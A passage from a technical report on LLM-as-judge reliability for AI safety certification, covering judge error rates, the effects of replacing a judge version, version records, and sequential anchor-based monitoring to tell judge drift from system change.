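A judge's error rates can also change with the subject of the prompts or the form of the responses. In a poster, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups of responses, such as short and long ones, then correcting each group's result and averaging them. Hazard categories would be natural groups for a safety test, but each would need its own safe and unsafe calibration items, and the method can't correct for unmeasured differences.

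Confidence calibration, the match between a judge's stated confidence and its accuracy, has the same problem. Afrin and Shihab tested 1,176 transfers of confidence adjustments between subjects such as mathematics, summarisation and programming, and found it safer to fit an adjustment to 16 labels from the new task than to borrow one from another. In the main group of 448 transfers, borrowed Platt scaling made the judge's probabilities worse in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for temperature scaling, a simpler method, when fitted to the new labels. The tests used small data sets and mostly small judges, so the percentages may not apply to frontier models.

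Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee a repair using only unlabelled material from the new subject. Two subjects could have responses and judge scores that look identical, even though 25% of the responses are correct in one and 75% in the other. Any method that uses only the responses and scores must give the same probability for both, so it will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points for one of them.

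Comparing accuracy on the old and new subjects was a weak way to detect a bad transfer in the experiments. A formal test based on the difference in accuracy detected only 13% of the harmful transfers, even with 1,024 labels from each subject. Those labels would be more useful for a new calibration.

### Judges without reference labels

Without any reference labels, a certification body can't turn an observed rate into a true one, because the judge's error rates can't be determined from its verdicts alone. An observed rate of 7.5% corresponds to a true rate of 7.5% if the judge is perfect, about 3% if its sensitivity (s) is 0.9 and its false-positive rate (f) is 0.05, and 8.3% if s is 0.9 and f is zero.

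An imperfect judge may still show which of two systems is safer. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that a judge with two labels ranks systems correctly, given enough data, if it does better than chance and has the same error rates on every system. This is because, in the observed-rate formula, a higher true rate always produces a higher observed rate when s and f are fixed and s is greater than f. If a judge may treat its own responses differently, the proof requires at least two judges and four systems.

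With three or more labels, equal error rates are no longer enough. Suppose that a judge gives 100 responses from each of two systems a score of 0 for safe, 1 for borderline or 2 for unsafe. Two explanations fit the same verdicts:

| | System A: safe / borderline / unsafe | System A: total harm score | System B: safe / borderline / unsafe | System B: total harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the judge is perfect | 60 / 30 / 10 | 50 | 72 / 9 / 19 | 47 |
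| If it calls a quarter of borderline responses unsafe | 60 / 40 / 0 | 40 | 72 / 12 / 16 | 44 |

The first row also shows the judge's actual verdicts. B is safer if the judge is perfect, and A is safer if the judge is too strict with borderline responses. More verdicts from the same judge would not show whether A or B is safer, and Vossler and colleagues prove that adding judges does not remove the problem in general.

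They therefore recommend calculating rankings under a range of assumptions about the judge's errors. The rankings were stable on some of the five benchmarks, such as GPQA's science questions, but not on others, such as Omni-MATH's mathematics problems. Even a stable ranking would not support a certificate by itself, because the safest system on the list may still exceed the tolerance.

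## Experiments that replace the judge and keep the responses

A certifying body will eventually have to replace its judge, because providers keep retiring models and releasing new ones. Anthropic alone released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. Researchers test the effect of a replacement by having the old and new judges score the same stored responses. Any difference in the scores then comes from the judges or from random variation between runs.

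*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) compared the ratings that different AI judges gave to the same papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. On a random sample of 183 papers, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% on the "accept" side of the scale, and Opus 5.5 rated only 10% there. No paper moved from the "reject" side to the "accept" side. Replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Hydrogen lowered the share of accepts from 68% to 15% on 60 papers. If "accept" had meant "safe", switching Opus versions would have raised the measured unsafe rate from 38% to 90%.

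The two Opus versions still ranked papers in a similar order. On another 57 papers, their rankings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same version. Guo also tried to align them by stating in the prompt that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% of a small sample, and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

A harsher judge may still be a better one. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, and Opus 4.6 listed 12. When a third model checked a sample of these against the papers, it found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's. Opus 5.5 was therefore harsher partly because it found more faults, most of which seem to have been real. Only a comparison with human labels can show which judge's verdicts are closer to the standard the certifying body wants to apply.

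### Changes of origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three ways in which a replacement can change the scores. They describe a judge's score for an item as

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the judge's assessment of the item on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, and w is the weight the judge gives each criterion. The offset b raises or lowers all scores, and the function g converts the result to the scoring scale.

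- In an **origin** change, b moves. The new judge is harsher or more lenient but ranks items in the same order.
- In an **order** change, w moves. The new judge weighs the criteria differently, so some items change places.
- In a **resolution** change, g becomes nearly flat. The new judge gives almost every item the same score.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Four responses receive harm scores, and a score of 6 or more counts as unsafe.

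| Judge | Response A | Response B | Response C | Response D | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| New judge, origin changed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| New judge, order changed | 2 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| New judge, resolution lost | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

After the origin change, lowering the threshold to 5 restores all the old verdicts. After the order change, the unsafe rate is unchanged, but the judge flags B instead of C, and no threshold can restore the old verdicts. After the loss of resolution, the judge flags either everything or nothing at any threshold.

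When a safety judge outputs only a label, as many do, an origin change moves its sensitivity and false alarm rate in the same direction. An order change can lower sensitivity while raising the false alarm rate. A loss of resolution brings the two rates close together, so Youden's J approaches zero and the Rogan–Gladen correction stops working.

### Three replacements of open-weight judges

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open-weight models. The models scored 348 machine-learning research proposals derived from conference submissions. Human reviewers had already rated the proposals and identified their faults. Forty-eight proposals (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary) served as anchors. The researchers preregistered each stage, fixing the prompts, analysis code and decision rules before they saw any scores from it.

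The table gives the change in average score, measured in standard deviations. The last column shows the share of the old judge's top 30% that the new judge replaced. A random selection would replace about 70%.

| Replacement | Shift on the anchors | Shift on the wider pool | Turnover in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
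| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

The new version of Qwen mainly shifted scores upward, rating weak, middling and strong proposals more generously than the old one. A simple adjustment could remove most of the difference in average scores. But a linear adjustment explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual scores moved, so it would not have restored the old verdicts on individual proposals.

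Gemma is an example of an order change. Compared with its predecessor, Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest. These differences nearly cancelled out in the average, so a certifying body that compared only average scores could have concluded that little had changed.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and the faults it listed separated clean proposals from flawed ones better than its predecessor's did, so the failure occurred when it converted its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores. The model's scores did not bunch together this way when it graded 48 pieces of computer code.

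The 59% turnover for Mistral needs careful interpretation because at most 7% of proposals could have scored above the common value, so the tie-breaking rule chose at least three quarters of the new top 30%. A later analysis in the same paper gives turnovers of 34% to 52% for the three pairs. Some turnover also occurs when the same judge scores the material twice. After subtracting this noise, Zhang and Yang attribute 12 percentage points of turnover to the new version for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

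The researchers also tested whether a difference in knowledge caused the versions to disagree. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal and, as a placebo, general facts about the research area that didn't concern the proposal itself. The facts about the proposal narrowed the gap no more than the placebo did, so a certification body probably can't align two judges by adding background information to their prompts. However, the facts covered few of the faults that human reviewers had found, and expert-written evidence might work better.

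### Calibrate, rescore or withhold

After an origin change, the body can calibrate the scores by using items that both judges have scored to convert one scale to the other. After an order change, it must either have the new judge rescore the old material or keep the old judge. If resolution is lost, it should withhold the new judge.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to the judges to decide which repair is needed. Both judges score the anchors several times, and the tester asks three questions in order:

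1. Has the new judge stopped telling items apart? If more than half of its scores are identical, or if clean and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations, withhold it.
2. Do the two judges rank items less consistently than either judge does when it repeats its own scoring? If so, rescore the material or keep the old judge.
3. Do the judges disagree about whether an item passes in more than 10% of cases? If so, calibrate.

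The researchers set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so they tested them on two new pairs of commercial models. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the audit correctly found that the new judge could still tell good proposals from bad ones but needed calibration. On the wider pool, calibration reduced disagreement at the pass mark from 33% to 19% of verdicts.

The second question may be stricter than the researchers intended. The two Qwen versions agreed at 0.61 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. One version agreed with itself at 0.70 and the other at 0.68. Taken literally, the rule would require rescoring, but Zhang and Yang treat Qwen as a case for calibration. A certifying body should expect any replacement judge to change the ranking somewhat and decide in advance how much change it will accept.

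Anchors can also overestimate or underestimate a shift. Gemma 4 looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but 0.11 stricter on the wider pool, where the difference could have been due to chance. GPT-5.5 showed a shift of 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. The anchors included deliberately clean and flawed proposals, which makes them good for detecting a broken judge but unrepresentative of ordinary material. A certification body also needs a random sample of real test responses to estimate how a replacement judge will change its unsafe rate.

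The study used no safety data, so its thresholds and percentages may not carry over to judges that look for dangerous instructions. It does show which kinds of change can occur and how to look for them.

### Measuring severity in essay scoring

Origin changes are closely related to severity, which educational testers have studied in human examiners for decades. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied the testers' methods to 12 judge models from four providers. Each judge scored each of 2,377 essays at least three times. Of these essays, 977 were in Portuguese, written as practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 were in English.

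On the Portuguese exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B graded essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded them 189 points below it, a spread of 219 points. But all 12 judges correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. A body that chose a judge by correlation would see little difference between them, although the choice could decide whether an essay passed.

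Human examiners also differed in this study, but much less. On the English essays, two trained raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range, while the judge models spanned 15% to 33%. Comparing two people with 11 models exaggerates the contrast, since a larger group usually has a wider range. After adjusting for this, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters'.

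Sunkavalli then compared older and newer models on the Portuguese essays. A positive number means that the newer model was more lenient.

| Replacement | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance could plausibly explain, and they went in different directions, even within the Sonnet family. The newer version was stricter in Guo's two main comparisons and more lenient in two of Zhang and Yang's three, so a body can't predict from a model's release date whether it will be stricter.

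Two of Sunkavalli's preregistered predictions failed. The first was that a new version would change a judge's severity but not its agreement with humans, but agreement also changed in four of the five replacements. The second was that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with humans. The correction swapped some adjacent judges in the ranking, but no swap was larger than chance could produce. The test could detect only large changes, so smaller ones remain possible.

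The study also lost a judge, Claude Sonnet 4, between the Portuguese and English rounds, when the hosting platform classified it as a legacy model and blocked the researcher's access. Sunkavalli kept its Portuguese scores but could not collect English ones. If a certifying body lost its judge halfway through a round of tests, it would have assessed some systems with one judge and the rest with another.

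### Which remedies worked

Sunkavalli tested several calibration methods on essays not used for calibration. Without calibration, the judges' typical error was 191 points. Subtracting each judge's average error on 10 human-scored anchor essays reduced this to 167 points, or to 160 with 100 anchors. A straight-line adjustment with 100 anchors reduced it to 154. Calibration therefore removed the judges' general harshness but left most of the disagreement about individual essays.

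The effect was larger at a pass mark of 600. Before calibration, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The increase in wrongly passed essays could be unacceptable in safety certification, even though total error fell from 57% to 26%.

Scoring an essay repeatedly made the average more stable but didn't correct the bias. Scoring each criterion in a separate call worked better against the halo effect, in which a general impression influences every individual score, and roughly halved the measured effect from 0.31 to 0.16. The corrections may not transfer to other material, though. For several judges, replacing the five-part rubric with a single overall score greatly changed severity on the same essays.

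Guo also tried a different method, letting each version accept its own top 30% of papers. The two Opus versions then agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 with their original ratings. But this method sets the pass rate in advance, so if a certifying body flagged the worst 30% of every system's responses, every system would have a measured unsafe rate of 30%. A body could use percentiles to set a threshold on a fixed anchor set, but not on the responses of the system under test.

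### How many anchors a safety judge needs

Twenty anchor essays were enough to detect four of Sunkavalli's five version changes. The test compares the two judges' scores on each essay, then divides the average difference by its standard error. If the differences have a standard deviation of 60 points, which is within the range Sunkavalli observed, the standard error with 20 essays is 60/√20, or about 13 points. A shift of 133 points is then about 10 standard errors and easy to detect, but a shift of 19 points is only 1.4 standard errors. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 6 points, so the smaller shift is about three standard errors.

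Safe-or-unsafe labels carry less information than scores, so detecting small changes takes many more anchors. Suppose a new judge's false alarm rate is 5% instead of 2.5%, and every changed verdict goes from safe to unsafe. Among 20 safe anchors, the expected number of changed verdicts is 0.5. A simple sign test needs at least six such changes to be significant at the 5% level. The body would need about 370 safe anchors for a 90% chance of seeing that many. It would also need a separate set of unsafe anchors to detect a fall in sensitivity.

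### A newer judge may not be better

Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 judge and four successive releases of MiniMax on four sets of human judgments. They tested all 18 steps from one judge to the next and corrected for the number of tests. Only the step from Qwen3's smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to the next size up reliably improved accuracy, and only on two of the four datasets. On one of those, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before.

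No judge led on every dataset. GLM-5.1 was best on two, and MiniMax-M2.7 and mimo-v2-pro were best on one each. A high rank on a public benchmark is therefore a weak reason to replace a qualified judge.

### Replacing the prompt and keeping the model

Editing a judge's prompt can move its scores across the whole scale. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (2026), an ICLR workshop study, ChatGPT scored the same eight Gemini outputs with three versions of a judge prompt. The average score was 0 out of 10 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. Eight outputs are far too few to show how often this happens.

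Some of a judge's instructions may come from software that the tester didn't write. Guo ran the Claude models through Claude Code, which adds its own general instructions in a system prompt. When Guo replaced this prompt with a single line, the share of papers that Opus 4.6 accepted fell from 82% to 57%, while all 24 ratings by Opus 5.5 stayed the same. Testing only the newer model would have missed the software's effect.

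Missing records can make a change in accuracy impossible to explain. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But when the software couldn't read a first-round answer, it recorded a vote for answer A. The researchers had not saved the raw outputs or a record of which ones the software failed to read, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from debate rather than these default votes.

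### The case for freezing a judge

These findings are a strong reason to freeze the judge for as long as a certification body wants to compare results. If the weights, prompt, settings and code all stay fixed, a difference between two systems' rates cannot come from a change in the judge. The judge may still make different errors on different systems, as the HarmBench classifier did.

A judge with open weights is much easier to freeze. The body can download the model and record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the files. Any change to a file gives a different hash, so an auditor can check years later that the weights are the same. Zhang and Yang pinned all six of their open-weight judges to exact revisions this way. The body also has to preserve or record the software and hardware that run the weights, because they can still affect the output.

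With a hosted model, the body depends on the provider to keep the judge unchanged. Many providers offer dated snapshots, which are supposed to stay the same until they are retired. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an effect that appeared in all eight runs with a dated GPT-4o snapshot in May 2026 disappeared in all eight runs in June, and attributes this to an unannounced update. The evidence for an update is indirect and comes from one case, but a body that can't inspect the weights can't rule out such a change, so it needs continuous monitoring.

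### What freezing costs

A frozen judge can become less accurate because the systems it judges keep changing. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained small judge models to pick the correct answer from a pair. Some judges learned from the answers of older, weaker models, and others from those of newer, stronger ones. The researchers then tested each judge on both kinds of answer, and counted a verdict as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders. They measured

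change on newer answers = old judge's accuracy on newer answers − its accuracy on older answers

gain from retraining = new judge's accuracy on newer answers − old judge's accuracy on the same answers

On difficult mathematics problems, every old judge did worse on the newer answers, across all nine combinations of model and training method. This alone doesn't prove that the judges had aged, since stronger models may make subtler mistakes that any judge would find harder to spot. Comparing old and retrained judges on the same answers gives better evidence. The retrained judges did better in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points.

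The retrained judges were about as accurate on the older answers as the old judges, and sometimes more accurate. Nearly all the judges did worse on questions that had not appeared in their training. A certifying body that replaces its test prompts, perhaps because the old ones have leaked, may therefore make a specialised judge less accurate even if the systems under test stay the same.

The study used mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and the models it called "newer" are now old. Large general-purpose judges may age more slowly than small specialised ones. Even so, a frozen judge clearly risks becoming less sensitive in safety tests, because new systems may give harmful help in forms it has rarely seen. A body that freezes a judge has to keep collecting human labels on responses from new systems and requalify the judge on them.

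A reasonable compromise is to freeze the judge for one edition of a certificate, with a fixed end date. During that period, the certification body can qualify a successor without changing the results of systems already under test. An open-weight judge suits this arrangement best because no provider can withdraw it early. If only a hosted model is accurate enough, the body should qualify a second judge from another provider in advance.

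### What a version record must contain

The record should let an outsider rebuild the judge or, if the model is no longer available, see exactly what the body used. Any change to an entry in the first five rows requires a new version number.

| Part of the record | What to include |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact name and dated version, provider, file hash for open weights, dates of use and any announced retirement date |
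| Hosting | Platform, client program, serving software, hardware and numerical precision, as far as the body can find out |
| Instructions | Full text of the prompt and rubric, plus any system prompt that the client adds |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, output limit, random seed and number of runs |
| Reading and counting | Parser code, treatment of refusals and unreadable outputs, threshold, and rules for ties and votes |
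| Evidence | Versions of the calibration and anchor sets, error rates by hazard category, raw outputs and the share that the parser could not read |

Several of these entries come from problems described above. Guo recommends reporting the client and the reasoning effort along with the model version. Yang and colleagues ask for the parser's success rate, its fallback rule and the number of valid items. In slides for the workshop study, Yuchen Zhu lists the judge version among the fields to log with the results, so that nobody accidentally pools scores from different versions.

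A written record can't show whether a hosted model has changed while keeping the same name. *Position: ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* (2026) suggests that researchers attach a small set of standard probes and machine-readable records to their results. A later tester could send the same probes and compare the answers. The proposal concerns research papers, but a certifying body could publish similar probes. It should keep its anchor set private, because developers could train their systems on it if it were public.

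### When the old and new judges must run side by side

A certification body should run the old and new judges on the same responses before it changes the model, the prompt, the rubric or any setting that affects the output. It has to start this comparison while the old judge is still available. After Sonnet 4 disappeared from the platform, nobody could produce its missing English scores. The body should therefore start the comparison as soon as it receives a retirement notice, even if it has not chosen a successor.

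Some changes don't require the body to call the judge again. It can run a new parser on the judge's saved raw outputs or apply a new threshold to saved numerical scores. It must still re-estimate the error rates, because either change can alter which responses count as unsafe.

For a full replacement, both judges should score the anchor set and a recent random sample of responses from several systems. Each should score them at least twice so that the body can tell a real change from noise. People then need to label the random sample, or at least every response the judges disagree on and, to catch shared errors, a random selection of those they agree on.

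Human labels will usually be the main expense, because model calls are cheap. Sunkavalli's 110,571 calls cost about $460, or 0.4 cents each, although calls to safety judges that read long conversations would cost more.

Before the comparison, the body should decide what result would stop the replacement. Zhu recommends treating a prompt edit like a software migration, with a small trial first and written criteria for going back to the old version. For a safety judge, the criteria could limit how far sensitivity may fall in each hazard category and how much false alarms may rise. An improvement in one category should not offset a serious loss in another.

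It is harder to decide whether existing certificates should stand. Suppose a system passed with a measured unsafe rate of 4% under a 5% tolerance, but the rate is 7% when the new judge scores the same stored responses. The new judge may have detected harm that the old one missed, or raised more false alarms. The body should have experts review the responses on which the verdicts differ and estimate the rate again before it withdraws the certificate. It should start with systems that passed by a narrow margin, since even a small change in the judge could reverse their result.

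## Monitoring: telling a changed judge from a changed system

A judge can also change without anyone deciding to replace it. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether compressing a language model by storing its weights in fewer bits changes how it responds to stereotypes. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 4 Argon, gave each answer one of six labels. ENDORSE meant that the answer treated the stereotype as true, and COMPLY meant that it went along with a loaded request without asserting the stereotype.

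One day after the first scoring, Ferrara had both judges rescore 150 of the same answers. Gemini moved 24 of 75 answers out of ENDORSE, 17 of them to COMPLY, and moved none into it. Random variation would probably have moved some answers the other way too. The likely cause was an automatic update to the command-line client that sent the requests to Gemini. After the update, which happened between the two rounds, each call contained about 520 extra input tokens before Ferrara's prompt. Ferrara had not recorded the earlier client versions, so this explanation is hard to confirm.

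Claude's repeat labels matched its first labels on 95.3% of the decisions about whether an answer endorsed the stereotype, so Ferrara made it the primary judge. Claude may also have shifted slightly, because all seven labels that changed became ENDORSE. If both directions were equally likely, seven changes would all go the same way only about 1.6% of the time.

Ferrara then fixed the Gemini client at one version, turned off automatic updates and rescored the affected comparisons on a single day, using samples of 150 answers in place of the larger sets. Rescoring on a later day had lowered Gemini's endorsement rate from 12.5% to 8.5% in one set and raised it from 18.9% to 20.4% in another, so no single adjustment would have corrected the old labels.

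Such a change can mislead testers. In one comparison, Gemini labelled a full-precision model's answers before Ferrara fixed the client version, then labelled new answers from a moderately compressed copy of that model afterwards. The compressed model endorsed stereotypes 7.0 percentage points less often by Gemini's labels, but 0.5 points more often by Claude's. A tester using only Gemini could have concluded that compression had made the model safer.

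### Why a fixed anchor set isolates the judge

If a certifying body keeps testing a certified system and the measured unsafe rate rises from 4% to 7%, the system may have become less safe or the judge may have become harsher. A judge that becomes more lenient is more dangerous than one that becomes harsher, because the measured rate can stay the same while the system becomes less safe.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two explanations with an anchor set, a fixed collection of responses that people have already labelled. At regular intervals during testing, the current judge scores a randomly chosen anchor. That score depends only on the judge and the anchor, which never changes, so a change in the system cannot affect it. If the anchors go through the same client, prompt and parser as the real responses, they test the whole instrument. Ferrara's 150 answers worked as an improvised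 anchor set.

Li's method measures the gap between the judge's score and the human score, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

A value of 0.5 means that the two scores match. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores every anchor, and the average of g becomes the baseline, g₀. A judge that was always a little generous therefore triggers an alarm only if it becomes more or less generous. The body could detect a change just as well by comparing new verdicts with the judge's own first verdicts, as Ferrara did, but it needs the human labels to find out whether the new verdicts are better or worse.

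### Why repeated testing at a fixed level fails

Testing the gap for significance after every anchor reading, and raising an alarm whenever the result is significant at the 5% level, makes a false alarm more likely than the 5% chance for a single test. Each repetition gives random noise another chance to trigger an alarm. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls this practice "peeking at p-values". In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), testing the same growing data set five times raised the false alarm rate to 16.5%.

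Testing after every reading is even worse. Li tested a moving window of recent readings on streams in which nothing had changed, and the test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in one data set and 67% in another. A body could avoid the problem by testing only once, on a date chosen in advance, but it might use a changed judge for months before finding out.

### Betting against an unchanged judge

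Li's alternative treats monitoring as a series of bets. For each rubric, the body opens two imaginary accounts, each containing 1 unit of money. One bets that the judge has become more lenient and the other that it has become harsher. After each anchor reading, the body updates them:

lenient account = previous amount × (1 + λ × (g − g₀))

harsh account = previous amount × (1 − λ × (g − g₀))

In Li's data, a higher score means a better response, so a rising gap means a more lenient judge. The size of the bet, λ, may depend on earlier readings but not on the next one. A cap on λ keeps the accounts from going below zero.

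If the judge has not changed, g equals g₀ on average and the bets are fair. The chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half, as *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains. By the same rule, called Ville's inequality, the chance of ever multiplying it by 200 is at most 1 in 200. Because this bound covers the whole series of bets, the body can look at the accounts after each reading without raising the risk of a false alarm above the limit it chose.

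The alarm threshold is

threshold = 2 × number of rubrics / error budget

With five rubrics and a 5% error budget, the threshold is 10 / 0.05, or 200. Each of the ten accounts has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching it by luck, so the chance that at least one of them does is at most 5%.

Suppose the judge becomes more lenient and all its scores rise by 0.1. The gap statistic then rises by 0.05. With a bet of 1 and no noise, the lenient account grows by 5% per reading and passes 200 after 109 readings (1.05¹⁰⁹ ≈ 204). If the judge scores one anchor for every five new responses, the alarm comes after about 545 responses. Noise delays the alarm somewhat, to an average of about 120 readings if the difference between judge and human scores has a standard deviation of 0.2.

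The guarantee depends on an accurate baseline. Li replayed stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave the same anchor the same score and g₀ was exact. A live judge's scores vary between runs, so a baseline from one pass over the anchors will be slightly wrong. The accounts would then be betting on a small but permanent difference, and one could eventually raise a false alarm. The body can reduce this risk by scoring the anchors several times at the start and by ignoring changes below a size set in advance.

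### Deciding what changed

Li monitors the system by using a separate group of accounts to bet that the quality of its new responses has fallen more than 0.05 below its usual level on some rubric and topic. A cheap judge scores every response, and the main judge scores a sample to correct the cheap one.

A harsher main judge can set off this system alarm as well, sometimes before the anchors react. Li's rule therefore waits for a set number of responses, called the guard window:

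- If the anchor alarm comes before the system alarm or within the guard window after it, the verdict is "judge".
- If the system alarm comes and the guard window passes without an anchor alarm, the verdict is "system".
- If neither alarm comes, the verdict is "none".

When both the judge and the system have changed, the verdict is "judge", because the evidence against the system came from a judge that the certification body can no longer trust. The system needs a new assessment after the judge is repaired.

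### How well it worked

Li tested the method on 1,498 assistant answers and 1,498 summaries, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the main judge. Each experiment used 60 simulated streams of 1,200 responses, and the change came after the first 300. The error budget was 10% for each group of accounts, looser than in the example above.

Replacing the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the average score of the assistant answers by 0.02 to 0.07 on four of the five rubrics. Detection depended heavily on the supply of anchors:

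| Anchors | Readings | Detected, assistant answers | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One per 20 responses | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | One per 8 responses | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | One per 5 responses | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

Two of the 60 alarms probably came before the change, because another comparison in the paper gives a detection rate of 97% and seems to exclude early alarms. The median delay was 498 responses, or about 100 anchor readings. The method never attributed this version change to the system, partly because its explanations involving a system change cover only falling scores, and the new judge mostly raised scores.

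A stricter judge prompt was a harder test because it lowered scores on most rubrics, which could make a healthy system look worse. Li ran 120 streams of assistant answers with this change, and in half of them the system had also declined. With a guard window of 50 responses, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 streams. With a window of 300, it made this error in 10 streams and correctly identified the judge in the other 110. On summaries, where the stricter prompt changed scores more, the wider window reduced the errors from five to none.

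With too few anchors, the method can mistake a change in the judge for a change in the system. When Li simulated a large change in the judge with only 50 anchors and one reading per 20 responses, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 streams. This error can be worse than a missed alarm because a certifying body could withdraw certificates from systems that had not changed.

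The wider window did not increase false verdicts against the judge, but it delays a verdict against a system that has become unsafe. A certifying body should therefore start a human review as soon as the system alarm sounds and use the window only to decide the cause. It also shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm as proof of safety. In 60 cases on assistant answers where only the system had declined, Li's method identified 41, missed 17 and wrongly attributed two to the judge.

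These experiments used quality scores rather than safe-or-unsafe labels. For such labels, suppose a body keeps separate accounts for safe and unsafe anchors, with a 5% error budget and the best possible bets. By the usual approximation, it would need about 100 readings of unsafe anchors to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, and about 900 readings of safe anchors to detect a fall in the false alarm rate from 5% to 3%. Most of these readings should be of different anchors, since a judge will usually repeat its verdict on an anchor it has already scored.

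### What anchors can miss

Anchors lose their value if they leak into a judge's training data, because a new version could then give the familiar verdicts on them while scoring other responses differently. Zhang and Yang found that the newer of their two Qwen judges could identify 29% of the research proposals in their test, compared with 12% for the older one. The two versions' scores also differed more on the proposals that a judge could identify. Identifying a proposal shows at most earlier exposure to it, not training on the labels. The identifiable proposals were also older and more highly rated.

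A body that uses a hosted judge sends its anchors to the provider every time it checks the judge, although it can keep the human labels to itself. It should get the provider to agree not to train on the anchors. It can also split the anchors at random and hold one half back. If a new version of the judge agrees with experts much more often on the used half than on the unused half, the used half has probably leaked.

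Human labels can also become outdated. Suppose experts decide that a kind of medical advice they once accepted is unsafe. An unchanged judge will keep matching the old labels, so no alarm will sound even though both are now wrong. If the provider then updates the judge to follow the new standard, the anchors will raise an alarm about an improvement. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically. The body should set a new baseline when it does so and keep the old labels, so that it can tell a change in the standard from a change in the judge. (How often to do this is a question of recalibration intervals, which metrologists have studied for other instruments.)

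Some errors arise because the system's responses change while the judge stays the same. Two of Ferrara's compressed models, both versions of Qwen, just repeated the opening of the article they were supposed to continue, one in 26% of its answers and the other in 53%. Before Ferrara introduced a rule for these repetitions, Claude labelled 55 of them ENDORSE among one model's 800 answers. That alone would have raised the model's measured endorsement rate by about seven percentage points, although the model had written almost nothing of its own. Anchors from before the change would contain few such responses and would show a stable judge. The body can find these errors only by having people label some of the system's current responses.

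Anchors are also poor at detecting a change that affects only one hazard category. Li's method combines all categories, so if the judge becomes more lenient in one of ten equally common categories, the average moves by only a tenth of that change. With the noise assumed earlier and the best possible bets, a shift of 0.1 in one category would take roughly 4,200 readings to detect. Separate accounts for each category would need about 1,000 readings in total, despite their higher threshold. Li chose combined accounts because they are faster when the judge changes in every category. A safety certificate with claims about individual hazards needs separate accounts.

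Opposite changes can also cancel out. If half of the anchors are unsafe, a judge whose sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% while its false alarm rate rises from 5% to 15% still flags the same number. Similarly, when Li switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average correctness score moved by only 0.008, but the two judges gave different scores to 30% of the answers. Reporting results separately for safe and unsafe anchors would catch the first kind of change. To catch the second, the body should also count the anchors whose verdicts changed and compare that number with the normal variation between runs.

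### Cheaper checks on the model

A body can also check a hosted model for changes without asking it to judge anything. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities of the possible first tokens of the reply. These vary slightly between calls, so the method compares averages. In laboratory tests it could detect a single step of extra training, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The team monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers for more than four months and found 36 likely changes at six of the providers.

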